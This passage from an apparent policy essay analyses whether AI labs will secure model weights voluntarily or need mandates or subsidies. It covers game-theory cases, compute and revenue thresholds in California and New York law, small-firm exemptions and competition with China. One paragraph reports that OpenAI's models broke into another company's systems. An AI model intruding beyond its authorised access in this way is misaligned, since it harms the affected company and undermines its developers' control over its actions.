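The other change puts most of the harm on outsiders. Suppose a theft lowers each lab's payoff by only 2 but does 20 in harm to the rest of the country. Each lab then gets 8 if neither secures itself and 7 if both do, so the labs are better off with no rule, and better information about each other will not help. This is the situation in Nevo's argument about harm to outsiders, and it supports either a mandate or a subsidy.

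The model also treats security as a one-time choice, but real labs compete year after year. In case (c), a lab that cheats gains 2 a year until its rival finds out. If the rival then drops its own security, the cheating lab loses 2 a year compared with cooperating. Frequent inspections could therefore make a voluntary agreement hold even in case (c), provided the labs expect to compete for a long time. Labs that expect a single AI system to decide the race have much less reason to keep such an agreement.

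### Which case fits the market

The labs' behavior suggests that the answer depends on the security level. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, which are mainly meant to stop attackers less capable than a determined state, without waiting for anyone else to act. In 2025 it expected them to require the work of roughly 5–10% of its employees, or 200 to 400 people in a company of 4,000. Anthropic accepted this substantial cost alone, which fits case (a).

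This evidence is weaker because Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risks that ASL-3 addressed. That may be right, but the company was judging its success against an easier standard than the one it had set earlier.

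At SL4, the policies of Anthropic and Google look more like cases (b) and (c), since both companies say the industry has to move together. But the companies have a reason to overstate what they would lose by going first, because a large loss would justify waiting, so the costs they have actually incurred are better evidence than the losses they say they fear.

OpenAI has accepted large costs on its own. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what the company called a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). So a leading lab can slow down for a while even if its rivals don't.

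But OpenAI acted after its own models had publicly broken into another company's systems. The incident had embarrassed it, and another could have driven away customers or brought lawsuits. A spy who copied the weights would cause none of that until someone noticed. OpenAI's spending is therefore good evidence that labs will pay to prevent harm that people would see and blame on them, but weaker evidence that they will pay to prevent a theft that might go unnoticed.

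Customers probably do little to change this. Businesses often ask software suppliers for certifications such as SOC 2, an independent audit of how a company protects data, and Anthropic lists SOC 2 among the frameworks it uses. These audits give a lab a commercial reason to reach roughly SL2 or SL3. But a bank that uses Claude wants its own records kept private, and copying the model's weights would not give a thief those records, so the bank has little reason to pay more for a lab at SL4.

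Separating (b) from (c) is harder. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. That suggests labs will follow a good example, as in case (b), but publishing a policy is much cheaper than isolating a data center. Better evidence would come from a lab that reached SL4 and let an auditor measure how many research hours and customers it lost because of the restrictions. If the losses were small and rivals soon followed, partnership would be enough. If rivals instead took its customers, the case for a mandate would be much stronger.

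Labs' support for common rules is also evidence about which case applies. In case (a), a lab would gain nothing from a rule because its rivals would already be secure. In (b) and (c), both labs do better if a rule binds them both. Anthropic has called for binding security duties, and OpenAI wants governments to require security and encourage investment in it. Their support counts against case (a) at the higher levels, unless they support rules because they expect the rules to hurt smaller competitors more.

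### Whom the laws cover

A mandate has to define which companies it covers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish and follow a safety framework that includes their practices for securing unreleased weights. The law does not specify how secure the weights must be. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses similar tests, and Illinois also has a law.

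| Rule | Computation used in training | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue, for the fuller duties |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

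A lab can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, so a legal threshold based on computation can apply while the model is still secret and nobody outside the lab has tested it. But computation is a poor measure of a model's ability if some labs can train much more capable models than others with the same amount.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how large this problem has become. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish made the same point and said that people tend to overestimate the figure, according to an article from a Chinese technology outlet (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,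 2026), adds that the count includes the later stages of training.

Most of those models would therefore not count as frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic is probably still covered, because a single model above the threshold is enough. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models were above it. But a company that trained only efficient models could not be covered at all, even if those models were as good as some of the best Claude models of 2026.

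Anthropic's lower threshold would help for a while. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps halving about every eight months, as researchers at Epoch AI estimated it did from 2012 to 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Lawmakers could keep lowering the number, but each cut would also cover more models that are far behind the frontier.

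The compute threshold also gets cheaper to reach. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training with 10²⁵ operations then costs about $14 million, and 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. Many startups could afford $14 million, which is why Anthropic's proposal also needs a test of revenue or spending. But that test would exempt a startup with no sales and a research budget of $900 million, however valuable its weights were to a spy.

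A threshold based on a model's ability would be closer to what matters. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He was proposing limits on development, but a security law could also use pretraining loss to decide which models need SL4. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, does not affect it. A lab could therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss.

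A law may work better with two steps than with a single threshold. It could cover companies based on their computation and spending, so that they know in advance whether it applies, and then set each model's security level by testing what the model can do. But the testers would need access before the lab finished training, because a thief could already copy a useful version by then.

### The burden on small firms

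Critics say security rules entrench large companies. Much of the cost is fixed, because a small lab needs a guarded facility and a team watching its network just as a large one does. If SL4 cost $500 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earned $1 billion. A large company might support a rule requiring SL4 even if it did not care about theft.

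The usual answer is to exempt small firms, and Anthropic wants regulators to spare them unnecessary compliance work. How safe an exemption is depends on whether other labs share the harm. In case (a), an exempt lab puts only itself at risk. In (b) and (c), a thief who can't get into the large lab goes to the small one, so the large lab spends 3 on security and still suffers 5 of harm. An exemption therefore does little damage if small labs' models are well behind the frontier. It could defeat the purpose of the rule if a small lab trains an excellent model with little computation, and Kaplan's figures make that more plausible.

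A subsidy is better suited to that small lab, because it protects the weights without driving the company out of business. The government could also pay for a secure data center and rent space to several labs, which would spread the fixed cost. The shared site would be a more attractive target, though, so it would need better protection than any one tenant would need alone. Both options would use taxpayers' money to protect private property and give labs a reason to request funding for measures they would have taken anyway. Officials could limit this by funding only measures beyond SL3, since the larger labs can pay for SL3 themselves.

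A threshold could also discourage growth. A lab with $490 million in revenue might delay a product to avoid duties that begin at $500 million. A law could phase in the duties, starting with incident reports and adding tests and stronger defenses as the company grew. That would reduce the incentive to delay, but it would also let a lab keep weak security for longer as its models became worth stealing.

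### Labs that American law does not bind

An American mandate can't bind labs in China, so if it slowed American labs by 10%, Chinese companies would gain 1.2 months on them each year. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants strict security in order to protect America's lead.

But theft also shortens that lead. Suppose a successful theft would move a Chinese lab forward by six months. Security that lowered the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points would save an average of 1.2 months of the lead a year, just enough to offset the slowdown. If it lowered the chance by 50 points, it would save three months. The objection is therefore strongest against measures that slow a lab considerably but do little to stop a skilled spy, and weak against measures that barely slow it, such as limiting how many people can copy weights.

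The objection also depends on what the security is for. If terrorists can download an equally capable Chinese model, guarding the American one does little to stop them. Google DeepMind makes this point when it says it may lower its recommended security level if similar public models are less secure. The objection applies less to espionage, because a state that wants an advantage over the United States gains little from a model that everyone already has.

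Competitors outside any agreement also raise the level of security that labs need. Anthropic's industry recommendations would set that level by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and would not treat members of the regime as threats to each other's weights. An agreement that included China could then reduce the cost of security, if the United States trusted China to comply. That is a large assumption, because Chinese spies are the main reason for the rule. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that even American companies find it hard to agree on limits among themselves.

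Checking such an agreement may also be getting harder. Many proposals depend on monitoring large data centers, because until recently nobody could train a leading model without one. backslashN worries that if frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could soon be enough. Lower computing needs also make stolen training methods more valuable to Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and so gain the most from learning how to train a good model with less computation. American rules that protect only weights would leave those methods exposed.
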